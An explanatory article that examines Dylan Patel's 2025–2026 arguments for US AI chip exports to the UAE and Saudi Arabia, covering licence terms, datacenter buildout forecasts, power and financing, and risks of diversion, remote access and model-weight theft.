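# Dylan Patel on the Gulf AI deals: chip exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia

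## What did the United States agree with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and what has been approved since?

In May 2025 the United States agreed to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia buy large numbers of advanced AI chips, the processors (also called GPUs or accelerators) that companies use to train and run AI models. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, was among the most prominent outside defenders of the two deals. He argued that they would bring American AI companies money and electricity, and that critics overstated the risk of chips reaching China, so long as the US government enforced security at the sites.

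SemiAnalysis studies AI chips, the datacenters that house them and the cloud companies that rent them out. It sells a newsletter and data models, including ones that track datacenter projects building by building, track AI chip orders and estimate what it costs to run an AI cloud. In *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, published on 16 May 2025, Patel, Ontiveros, Kourabi and two other co-authors judged that the deals raised "real concerns – but none that the US can't address". They kept their detailed supply figures for paying subscribers, so the article was also a pitch for the firm's products. Patel made the case alone in a talk the following month.

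### Why Gulf buyers needed licences

The US government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In 2023 it extended the restrictions to other countries, including the UAE, because it feared that Chinese buyers would get the chips through intermediaries, according to the Bloomberg report *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025). Companies then had to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, to ship such chips to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. Approval could come with conditions. In September 2024, for instance, the government allowed exports to a site that Microsoft operates in the UAE, with limits on access and use, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

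In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, while countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, were barred from buying them. All other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, faced caps. The figures below come from *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

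Through 2027, each middle-tier country could import a total of computing power equal to 49,901 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the industry standard. Newer chips are more powerful, so fewer fit under the cap. For Nvidia's GB300, the main chip in the Gulf deals, the limit was about 13,200, based on performance figures that CSIS took from SemiAnalysis. A local company that cut its supply ties with China and met strict security standards could import up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents (84,400 GB300s) by the end of 2027. American companies could place no more than 7% of their AI computing capacity in any one middle-tier country.

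The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, in the week of the Gulf deals, that it was rescinding the rule. In practice, BIS left a worldwide licence requirement in the regulations but stopped enforcing it for most countries. The older controls stayed in force, and buyers in both Gulf states still needed licences. Any company with its headquarters or parent in China also needs a licence, even if it takes delivery in the UAE, according to a June 2026 legal note on Mondaq.

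### The UAE terms

The partners announced the main project during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. G42, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI company, would lead construction of a datacenter campus with a planned 5 gigawatts (GW) of power. The first 1 GW, Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI and partners that include Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and SoftBank. G42 funds and owns the site, while Chavez expected American companies to run the AI systems inside it. The two governments also launched a cooperation framework, the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership.

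The chip numbers are less certain. On 13 May, Hawkins and colleagues reported, citing unnamed sources, that the UAE would be able to import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year through 2027. One-fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building datacenters in the country. Negotiations were still under way, and the sources warned that the terms could change.

Those sources put G42's share over the life of the deal at 1 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents, around four times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the company. By SemiAnalysis's figures, one GB300 does the work of about 3.8 H100s, so 100,000 GB300s a year for three years come to roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is within the sources' range, and the Diffusion Rule's limit was 320,000.

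Three days after the Bloomberg report, Patel and colleagues described the 500,000 chips as "a guaranteed import quota". That overstated the evidence, since in October 2025 Chavez still called the agreement preliminary, with its duration and final quantity uncertain. The security conditions were also unsettled. The UAE had made broad commitments in May to protect American technology, and Chavez expected the licences to bar Chinese technology and personnel from the sites and give US officials the right to inspect them.

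In return, the UAE was to invest in the United States. It had already pledged in March 2025 to spend $1.4 trillion on American technology, energy and infrastructure, which covers much more than AI. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) mentions reciprocal investments tied to the chips, of an unspecified amount, that the UAE agreed to before the first licences.

### The Saudi terms

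Saudi Arabia's agreement was a collection of company deals within a $600 billion economic package. Most of the AI deals involved Humain, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and launched that same month. Some commitments were much firmer than others, as the accounts by Patel and colleagues and by Chavez show.

| Parties | What they announced | How firm it was |
|---|---|---|
| Humain and Nvidia | 500 megawatts (MW) of systems over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s | A first order for the 18,000 chips; a plan for the rest |
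| Humain and AMD | Up to 500 MW of systems, worth about $10 billion | A plan |
| Humain and Amazon Web Services (AWS) | More than $5 billion for an "AI Zone" that AWS will operate | A joint investment; the split is undisclosed |
| Humain and Qualcomm | Processors and AI chips | A non-binding memorandum |
| DataVolt, a Saudi datacenter developer | $20 billion for datacenters in the United States | A pledge |
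| Oracle | $14 billion in Saudi Arabia over ten years | A commitment to invest |

The 18,000 GB300s were thus the only chips on order, and they still depended on export approval. Chavez found that nobody had disclosed a licence for them by October 2025. Humain's later Nvidia projects work out at about 3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 18,000 chips would draw about 56 MW, around a ninth of the planned 500 MW. The order would still have exceeded the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for all of Saudi Arabia.

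The Saudi arrangements had less of a government framework than the Emirati ones. Chavez found no public Saudi counterpart to the US–UAE partnership and no published security agreement for either the AWS or the Nvidia deal.

### The licences since October 2025

In October 2025 the US government gave its first approvals for chip exports to the UAE, in deals worth billions of dollars, but only to American companies such as Oracle, not G42. A G42 spokesperson told Semafor that the company had built its security to exceed the licence conditions. An analyst quoted by Semafor thought the Saudi deals were stalling even more.

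On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized two state-backed companies, G42 and Humain, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Trump hosted a US–Saudi investment forum for Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman the same day. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS would monitor, but gave no details of those requirements.

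For G42, 35,000 chips was about a third of its reported allowance for a single year. For Humain, it was almost twice its first order. But earlier that day Humain had announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, and the approval covered only about 6% of those.

G42 then agreed to let the US government monitor its UAE clusters. Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that the company would build a system that let American officials check whether the clusters were being used in breach of export rules, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

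On 10 July 2026 BIS went much further. Its new rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took the UAE out of two country groups that BIS uses for chemical, biological and missile controls. It placed the country in a group that gets many exemptions from licensing. BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips going to the UAE in general, but exempted three sets of recipients:

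- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, though not state-owned companies;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries;
- G42 and its cloud unit Core42, until 6 April 2027.

Only the exemption for G42 and Core42 has an end date. To keep it, they must either "become U.S. companies" by then or apply to BIS again. The rule does not define what would make them American. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, an analysis in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, took it to mean that G42 has to become American within nine months. That slightly overstates the requirement, since G42 can also reapply, and the Secretary of Commerce must decide on such requests within 30 days. Controls on particular end uses and end users, set out in a separate part of BIS's regulations, still apply to everyone on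 the list.

BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its improved export controls. The favoured group consists largely of NATO members and other allies. Freifeld (2026) reports in the Reuters article *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only country in the group outside the multilateral export control regimes, through which supplier states coordinate their rules. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the rule leaves no more room for debate inside the administration over licences for companies like G42. Under the old system, sceptical officials could object to each application.

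The April deadline has since raised the question of who should own G42. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. TNW notes that the report relied on unnamed sources, that G42 had made no final decision, and that a representative declined to discuss confidential talks. Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake already own shares in G42, but a majority sale would give American companies control. TNW plausibly explains the talks by noting that a company building a 5 GW campus cannot easily plan around a permission that expires in a few months.

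### Saudi Arabia's position and the 80/20 split

The July exemptions cover only recipients in the UAE, and Freifeld notes that Saudi Arabia is outside the favoured group. Humain has nonetheless begun to build, and its first AMD systems were serving customers by August 2026, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October it announced another project with Nvidia, with about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 MW, to start before the end of the year. An unnamed American customer will take 50 MW of that, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If these chips are in addition to the original 18,000 GB300s and are about as powerful, the total would exceed the 35,000 that Commerce approved in November 2025, and Humain would need further permission for some of them.

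BIS tightened its controls on other countries on 16 November 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the new rule requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the Commerce Secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The rule does not cover the UAE or Saudi Arabia, but this makes little difference for Saudi Arabia, whose buyers already needed licences. Members of Congress are also trying to attach several chip-control bills to the annual defense bill, though Hancock notes that the executive branch still controls export licences.

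It is unclear whether G42 must still leave four-fifths of the UAE's chips to American companies. The July rule contains neither the yearly quota of 500,000 chips nor the 80/20 split. Export licensing rules let G42 and the eight American companies import as many chips as Nvidia will sell them until April 2027, with no set ratio between them. But BIS described the exemptions as "consistent with" the May 2025 framework, and TNW still cited the 500,000 figure in September 2026. If the split still binds G42, it does so through that framework, whose chip numbers are known from press reports.

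Qatar's deal is easier to check because the US government published the numbers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), dated 23 November, provides for up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028: 100,000 for the national AI company and 200,000 for datacenters in Qatar that American companies operate. Qatar's own company gets up to a third of the total, compared with the fifth reported for G42, but Qatar's total is much smaller.

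## How large did Patel expect the buildout to be, and would it add to American compute?

Patel gave two forecasts for the Middle East, about a month apart, that differ by roughly 2 GW. In May 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast "north of 6 GW" of operating datacenter capacity in the region by 2030 and thought the total could be much higher. In June, in an engineering conference talk titled *The Geopolitics of AI Infrastructure*, Patel expected about 4 GW by 2030, compared with the 5 GW promised.

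The 4 GW and 6 GW figures may not measure the same thing. The firm's May forecast of 6 GW was for datacenters in general, so it may include ordinary cloud and corporate sites as well as AI clusters. In the talk Patel spoke of "the Middle East", but the 5 GW promise was for the Abu Dhabi campus alone. If his 4 GW also meant the campus, it is consistent with a regional total of 6 GW. If it meant the whole region, he had either cut the firm's forecast by a third or counted only AI sites, but he did not say which.

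Either figure was very large for mid-2025. Patel said xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did all its training on about 200 MW, which had cost more than $10 billion. OpenAI and its rivals had used 200 MW or less for the models they had released. The Abu Dhabi campus would have 25 times xAI's training capacity.

Patel got one Saudi project wrong. He said that DataVolt had already broken ground on a 2 GW datacenter at The Line, the city that Saudi Arabia wants to build in a straight line through the desert. According to the conference's annotated write-up of *The Geopolitics of AI Infrastructure*, NEOM, the development zone around The Line, had announced a 1.5 GW campus at a different place, Oxagon, to be built in phases. By September 2026, more than a year after Patel's talk, Humain and DataVolt had begun building the first 100 MW there, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data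 centre work* (2026).

### How many chips fit in a gigawatt

Comparing the deals' chip counts with the forecasts' gigawatts requires an estimate of power per chip. The AI policy researcher Lennart Heim, quoted in the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated that the 5 GW campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. That is 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling, networking and other equipment. Humain's October 2026 project with Nvidia implies 3.1 kilowatts per chip.

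| Chips | Power at 2 kW each | Power at 3.1 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 (first approval for G42) | 70 MW | about 110 MW |
| 100,000 (G42's reported yearly share) | 200 MW | 310 MW |
| 500,000 (the UAE's reported yearly quota) | 1 GW | about 1.6 GW |
| 1.5 million (three years of the quota) | 3 GW | about 4.7 GW |

One year of the full quota would therefore fill the 1 GW of Stargate UAE. The 35,000 chips first approved for G42 would fill between a third and just over half of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW. Filling Patel's 4 GW would take 2 million chips at 2 kilowatts each, or four years of the full quota.

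### The argument from money

"American compute" can mean chips on American soil or chips that American companies can use. Patel focused mainly on the companies, which were to get four-fifths of the UAE's chips. He thought Gulf money would let them use more chips than they could otherwise have paid for.

AI developers such as OpenAI rent most of their computing capacity. The owner of a cluster pays for the building and the chips up front, then collects rent over a contract of about five years. Patel estimates that the owner recovers this money only in the second or third year. If the tenant runs out of cash before then, the owner is left with a datacenter that few other customers are large enough to fill.

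In Patel's hypothetical example of the danger, Microsoft builds a $100 billion datacenter for OpenAI, which then fails to raise the $150 billion it needs to pay for it. Patel thought that Microsoft and OpenAI had loosened their partnership partly because OpenAI wanted more GPUs than Microsoft was willing to risk financing. Gulf funds and the Japanese investor SoftBank would take that risk. Patel joked that they were potentially "the most stupid investors in the world", but then said he thought the deals were good.

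Patel and colleagues had made the same case more soberly. Gulf investors had a much lower cost of capital than the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon). The hyperscalers had the cash, but finance chiefs like Microsoft's Amy Hood held back speculative projects even when customers were using almost all the existing capacity. The biggest projects of 2025 and 2026 also needed outside investors. Smaller companies that rented out GPUs, of which SemiAnalysis counted more than 150, had weaker credit, and a single rise in interest rates could end one of their projects.

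Patel said that the UAE would match each dollar it spent on AI infrastructure at home with a dollar spent in America, though it remained to be seen whether it would follow through. G42 already ran a 10 MW datacenter in Texas and had a 70 MW campus in upstate New York. By March 2026, G42 had four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026). Gulf money has therefore reached American sites, but those sites might have been built without it.

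### The argument from power

Patel's other argument was that the United States could not supply enough electricity. He projected a shortfall of 63 GW and said he had shown a chart of it to Energy Secretary Chris Wright in February 2025. SemiAnalysis estimated demand by tracking individual datacenters under construction, using satellite photographs, permits and regulatory filings. For supply, it made generous assumptions about new renewables, batteries and gas plants, and assumed that almost all the coal plants due to close would stay open.

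In the talk Patel also mentioned 44 GW of new power supply against 100 GW of new datacenters, which leaves a gap of 56 GW, not 63, and he did not explain the difference. Sourcery's *Current State of Global Chip Supply, Power Constraints, & Competition*, a write-up of another of his 2025 talks, gives consistent figures. Datacenters would need 88 GW by 2028 and fall 63 GW short, which implies a supply of about 25 GW. If only three-quarters of the demand appeared, they would need 66 GW and fall 41 GW short, which again implies 25 GW. The shortfall depends heavily on supply staying near 25 GW, no matter how much datacenter owners are willing to pay for more.

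The Gulf could fill only a small part of such a gap, since four gigawatts is about 6% of 63. The UAE also doesn't have that much spare power. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the country's current demand. Patel and colleagues expected the campus to run on solar, gas and nuclear power. They thought the Gulf's advantage was cheap energy and the capital to build quickly, while Americans waited for permits, grid connections and skilled workers.

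Based on these two arguments, Patel predicted that OpenAI would have more compute in 2027 or 2028 than it would have had without the deals. He said the extra capacity would not have been built in the United States.

### Would American buyers have taken the chips anyway?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz answered the SemiAnalysis article in a post that ChinaTalk published. He doubted that American companies were short of money, because the big technology companies were already investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year and could borrow cheaply, and xAI had no trouble raising funds for giant datacenters. He called this "a major crux" because Gulf money would add nothing if American companies could already afford every advanced chip on the market.

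He also argued that the supply of chips was essentially fixed because Nvidia and its suppliers were making as many as they could, so a chip sent to Abu Dhabi would mean one fewer somewhere else. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, predicted that the deals would "cannibalize US build-out". Patel and colleagues disagreed and expected Western buyers to gain.

Mowshowitz took the power argument more seriously and called electricity the clearly valuable thing the United States was getting. But he thought the American power shortage was a policy choice, because the country had plenty of natural gas and the government could have overridden permitting rules and built power plants.

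Much of this disagreement is about whether chips or powered sites will run out first. If American sites run out first, chips sit unused until they have electricity, and a Gulf datacenter adds to total compute. If chips run out first, the Gulf datacenter takes chips that an American one would have used. Even then, American companies would lose at most G42's fifth of the chips, since Microsoft, for example, could still use its own chips in Abu Dhabi. Patel and colleagues expected hyperscalers to use some of G42's chips as well.

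OpenAI could also gain while American companies as a whole did not. With a Gulf partner paying for the cluster, OpenAI could get a larger share of a fixed supply of chips, at the expense of other buyers. So Patel's prediction about OpenAI could come true even if Mowshowitz was right about chips.

### Patel's view of the bottleneck in 2026

In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel gave an answer much closer to Mowshowitz's. He said the main bottleneck was moving from power and datacenters back to chips. A chip factory takes two to three years to build, while a datacenter takes less than one. Chipmakers had already shifted much of their capacity from phones and PCs to AI, and had little left to shift. He said that when Google asked the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for more chips for 2026, TSMC could offer perhaps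 5–10% more.

Patel expected that by 2028 or 2029 the limit would be the supply of lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, which are made by the Dutch company ASML. He estimated that making a gigawatt's worth of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 2 million passes through these machines, or a year's work for three and a half of them. With about 700 machines in use by 2030, the industry could make chips for at most 200 GW a year, if it used the machines for nothing else.

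Patel was much less worried about American electricity supply than in 2025. When the interviewer suggested he thought power could be scaled arbitrarily, he replied, "Not arbitrarily, but yes." Datacenter owners could buy ship engines, fuel cells, converted aircraft engines or solar panels with batteries, and he expected about half of new capacity to have its own power supply by the end of the decade. Such power costs more than grid power, but electricity is a small part of the cost of running a GPU. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of an H100 from about $1.40 to $1.50 an hour. He still called the shortage of electricians and other workers a huge constraint, but expected companies to find ways around it.

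Patel put new American capacity in 2026 at roughly 20 GW, about five times the 4 GW he had expected the Middle East to reach in total by 2030. The 20 GW covers only the electricity that the servers draw, and the sites need 20–30% more in total. He also said that more than 70% of AI datacenters were still in the United States.

The interview seriously weakens the power argument for the Gulf deals. Patel may have been right about 2025, when power was a major bottleneck, but Stargate UAE opens in late 2026 at the earliest, after the bottleneck has moved from power to chips. When chips are scarce, a Gulf site adds compute only if it can switch them on sooner than an American site could. Some projects may manage this, since Patel also described delays at American datacenters, but the benefit is much smaller than filling a 63 GW gap.

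His argument about money holds up better, at least for OpenAI. He recalled that for about four months suppliers had refused to sign deals with OpenAI because they doubted it could pay. Mowshowitz's objection fits Google and Microsoft, which had the cash, but not OpenAI, which relied on others for financing. By the time of the interview, the problem had eased, and OpenAI had announced that it had raised $110 billion.

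Early orders could also increase the supply of chips over time. Patel said Nvidia had secured so much of TSMC's capacity because it committed to non-cancellable orders earlier than its rivals. Gulf buyers who committed money years ahead might likewise persuade manufacturers to expand. That would help in the late 2020s, but only until the industry ran short of ASML's machines.

OpenAI will probably gain only a modest amount of compute from the UAE. Patel expected the company to have about 6 GW by the end of 2026 and 10–12 GW by the end of 2027. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would be about 3% of the 2026 total, and all of Stargate UAE would be about a tenth of the 2027 total.

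### What the Gulf has built, and the Iran war

G42 and its partners began building Stargate UAE in 2025, at a projected cost of $30 billion. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that Khazna, G42's datacenter builder, said in early September 2026 that it was on track to deliver the first 200 MW in the fourth quarter. The site had not yet opened in late October, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. OpenAI has since dropped the Stargate name from its newer projects and pulled back from some other sites abroad, though it says it is making good progress in the UAE.

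Neither of Patel's 2025 forecasts allowed for a war. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon datacenters in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that included a map of its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack. In July satellite images showed damage to two Amazon datacenters in Bahrain after Iran claimed to have hit them with missiles. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

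The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources, describes a revised plan to spread most of the campus's 5 GW across the country instead of building all of it on one 26-square-kilometre site. The first gigawatt would stay where it is, with added protection. Officials are considering air defences, underground halls, and storing the most sensitive military data inside mountains. G42 replied that work was going as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details. Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan, or how much cost and delay the changes would add.

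Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks the war has not changed the basic case for building in the Gulf. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026), he points to the region's patient state capital, cheap energy and closeness to users in South Asia and East Africa. By his figures, Gulf defences stopped about 95% of Iranian missiles and drones, but about 400 got through by early May. That is a lot for anyone planning to put billions of dollars' worth of chips in one place, and he too recommends spreading the sites out.

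American companies have been more cautious than Gulf governments, though Amazon announced up to 50 MW for its Saudi AI Zone by 2028 and Microsoft planned to open a Saudi cloud region in November 2026. Winston Ma, an AI investor and New York University professor, told Fattah and colleagues that hyperscalers would probably hedge by spreading capacity around the world. He warned that without long-term commitments from them, the Gulf's projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". This is a problem for Patel's argument about money, because Gulf funding for a datacenter doesn't guarantee that an American company will rent it.

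Most of the planned capacity in Saudi Arabia is at an early stage. Humain plans more than 6 GW. It has picked a contractor for the infrastructure of a 6 GW campus, but only on an early-involvement basis, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports that in October Humain was seeking a builder for a 100 MW site in Riyadh that it could later double. A 500 MW datacenter with xAI, which Musk announced in November 2025, would be larger than everything Humain was building or tendering at Oxagon and Riyadh. The cloud company Nebius has become the first customer for Humain's NEOM campus, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

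Humain's finances also suggest that Gulf capital has limits. Hancock (2026) reports in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public and seeking billions of dollars from outside investors as the kingdom reins in its spending. Humain wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion, while Soliman estimates that a single gigawatt of AI compute costs $30–50 billion. The UAE seems to have more capital available, since MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, raised $49 billion for AI deals in July 2026.

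Patel's lower forecast now looks more realistic for AI datacenters. Stargate UAE would provide 1 GW, and Soliman puts Humain's 2030 target at 1.9 GW. If both are finished on time, the region would still need about another gigawatt to reach 4 GW. Most of the remaining plans, including the rest of the Abu Dhabi campus, have no published completion date.

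## How likely did Patel think it was that the chips would reach China?

Patel gave no probability. In May 2025, Patel and colleagues called the worry that the UAE's chips would end up in China "overplayed and unlikely". In a talk a month later, Patel said the deals carried "real risks", including smuggling, and that the US government was bad at enforcing export restrictions. He supported the deals both times.

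The word "unlikely" applied only to physical diversion, in which someone ships the chips on to China. Chinese companies could also rent the chips over the internet (remote access) while the chips stayed in Abu Dhabi. Spies could also copy the weights of an American AI model running in the Gulf. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

### Physical diversion

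Patel and colleagues thought smuggling was unlikely because American cloud companies would run most of the chips. Others would belong to firms such as G42 that had close links with American companies, or would serve American customers. They called operations outside American control "a tiny portion of the pie".

This argument is convincing for the four-fifths of the UAE's chips meant for American companies, because a company like Microsoft would gain nothing by smuggling its own hardware to China. It is much less convincing for the fifth meant for G42. A reported 100,000 chips a year is not tiny, and critics doubted that G42's American links made it trustworthy. The argument also doesn't cover Humain, which ordered its first 18,000 chips for itself.

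As a safeguard, Nvidia had suggested software that reports each chip's location. Patel and colleagues thought this somewhat useful, but warned that someone with physical control of the chips could defeat it, so they relied mainly on inspectors visiting the sites. Senators Tom Cotton and Elizabeth Warren have since proposed a law that would make the Commerce Department require security mechanisms for advanced chips, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026).

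### The dispute over counting racks

Patel and colleagues quoted David Sacks, the White House AI adviser at the time, to show that the White House took inspections seriously. Sacks had told Bloomberg that diversion was not difficult to prevent, because someone could visit a datacenter and count the server racks. He added that the racks are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so nobody could carry one off in a briefcase.

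Patel said that a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips holds 72. At that rate, the 35,000 chips first approved for G42 would fill fewer than 500 racks, which are easy to count. The full 5 GW campus, with up to 2.5 million chips, would have about 35,000 racks.

In the reply ChinaTalk published, Zvi Mowshowitz was alarmed that defenders of the deals quoted Sacks with approval. Counting racks does not show which chips are inside them or who is using them. Mowshowitz thought remote access was "far more likely" than physical diversion. He presumed that officials were planning better precautions than Sacks's remark suggested, but they had published no details.

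His criticism applies more to Sacks than to Patel and colleagues, who wanted inspections as one measure among many and dealt with renting separately. Still, the remark they cited to show that Washington was prepared is poor evidence of it.

Mowshowitz also asked o3, an OpenAI model, what share of the chips in a G42 datacenter would leak under this security regime, and it estimated 5–50%. Since G42 was to get a fifth of the chips, he converted this to 1–10% of all the computing power in the UAE, assuming no smuggling from the American companies' share. These figures are only illustrative, because o3 had no record of diversion from such a site. The model also wrote that export rules already prohibit remote access by barred users, but Congress was still trying to close a gap in the rules on remote access in 2026.

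Jordan Schneider, who added comments to the post, doubted that BIS had the staff for serious inspections. In 2022 Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, told him that the Commerce Department had just two people in China to do site visits. Schneider wrote that BIS's budget had barely changed since then and that the new administration had made cuts.

Wolf's figure was for China, so it is only a rough guide to what BIS could do in the Gulf. He also said the inspectors' success depended on whether the Chinese government let them in. The UAE is more cooperative. According to the July 2026 rule in the Federal Register, BIS has an export control presence there and works closely with the Emirati authorities.

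Schneider also worried about politics. He put his confidence at a "generous" 15% that the US government could solve the security problems and resist pressure from industry and politicians. He asked what would happen if an official tried to stop a shipment and a Gulf ruler called Trump.

### Remote access

Patel and colleagues were less confident about renting. They proposed strict know-your-customer (KYC) rules requiring cloud providers to vet anyone renting more than a set amount of computing power. The checks would exclude companies on the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist. Patel and colleagues wanted the joint US–Emirati working group to settle the details before the chips were running.

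They conceded that such checks can fail. TSMC had made most of the processors for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, despite the US restrictions on Huawei, because the orders came through another company, Sophgo. In his talk, Patel put the total at 2.9 million chips. That is almost twice the 1.5 million chips the UAE would get in three years under its reported quota, though Huawei's chips are weaker.

US law also has a gap. The licence requirement that Mondaq describes for Chinese-owned companies abroad covers exports of chips, so it doesn't apply when those companies rent computing time instead. In early 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to close the gap, according to *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), in which the advocacy group ARI urged senators to do the same.

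Under the July 2026 rule, BIS still requires a licence if G42 wants to pass its chips on to a company outside the approved list. But the rule contains no know-your-customer terms for customers who rent time on the chips, and *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (Il Foglio, 2026) points out that foreign clients can still rent them remotely. Chris McGuire, who led chip export policy in the Biden White House, warned that the UAE would become a back door for China.

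The US–Emirati working group has met in Washington. Officials there discussed G42's security framework and ways to protect American AI, according to UAE Preferred, a site that promotes the country.

American control of most of the chips does less to prevent Chinese customers from renting them than to prevent smuggling, because cloud companies make their money by renting to outsiders. A Gulf datacenter increases the amount of computing power that Chinese customers might rent, but the legal gap exists in other countries too, so they could look for computing power elsewhere.

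### Theft of model weights

Training an advanced model can cost billions of dollars, yet the finished weights take up only a few terabytes. Patel and colleagues thought this made them comparatively easy to steal. They proposed four layers of defence, so that one layer could stop what another missed:

- **Cyber:** Datacenter operators would keep customers' systems apart, as good American cloud companies do. The UAE would pay for American-led teams to search for weaknesses.
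- **Hardware:** Operators would keep weights in protected storage, and monitor and limit the data leaving it. They would also secure the supply chain.
- **Physical:** Inspectors would arrive unannounced, and operators would record what happens in and around the buildings.
- **Personnel:** Employers would check people's backgrounds, train staff to recognise insider threats and stay in contact with US and Emirati intelligence agencies.

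Patel and colleagues did not estimate how likely theft of model weights was. American companies cannot avoid this risk by running the chips themselves, since the most valuable weights in Abu Dhabi will probably be their own. Mowshowitz was glad that Patel and colleagues had raised the problem. He agreed that good security could reduce it, but did not know whether anyone would put such security in place, and thought failure "would be catastrophic".

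CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes its researchers' tour of a G42 datacenter. Representatives of G42 and Microsoft told them that its controls matched typical American commercial standards, and they found no evidence to the contrary. But the paper questions whether commercial security, in the UAE or the United States, would be enough against attackers working for a state. G42 seems to have met the American commercial standard, which Patel and colleagues had asked for as a minimum, but they had also asked for enough investment to resist well-funded states.

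### Did Patel contradict himself on enforcement?

Patel sounded much less reassuring in June. He said Saudi Arabia and the UAE were not allies and "conveniently play both sides". Even if nobody smuggled the chips to China, he said, someone might rent them to China. He said enforcement of export restrictions "sucks" and the US government would be unable to police the deals effectively.

Earlier in the talk, Patel had called sanctions "completely useless" because Huawei could still get the parts it needed. He also described a fine of about $1 billion against TSMC as a slap on the wrist. The May article had said only that TSMC could face a fine.

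He may partly have been reporting other people's views, since he summed up this list as "the arguments against" the deals. But he introduced the points as "real criticisms" and said "we know" that enforcement is poor, which sounds like his own opinion.

The two accounts of smuggling are compatible. Patel and colleagues called it unlikely mainly because American companies would hold most of the chips, and weak enforcement does not change that. They had also said that some of the benefits depended on Washington enforcing tight security.

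In a May article, Patel and colleagues wrote that the White House was "prepared to ensure the chips are where they are supposed to be". In a June talk, Patel doubted that the government was capable of this. The article had five authors and was partly a set of proposals, while the talk was informal and Patel's own, which may explain some of the difference.

Which view is right still matters, because inspections and KYC rules both need a competent enforcer. If enforcement is as bad as Patel said in June, the remedies he had endorsed in May do little to protect G42's own chips or prevent renting. The deals would then make sense only if their benefits outweighed the risks. Patel seems to have believed they did, but he discussed the risks and then the benefits without weighing them against each other.

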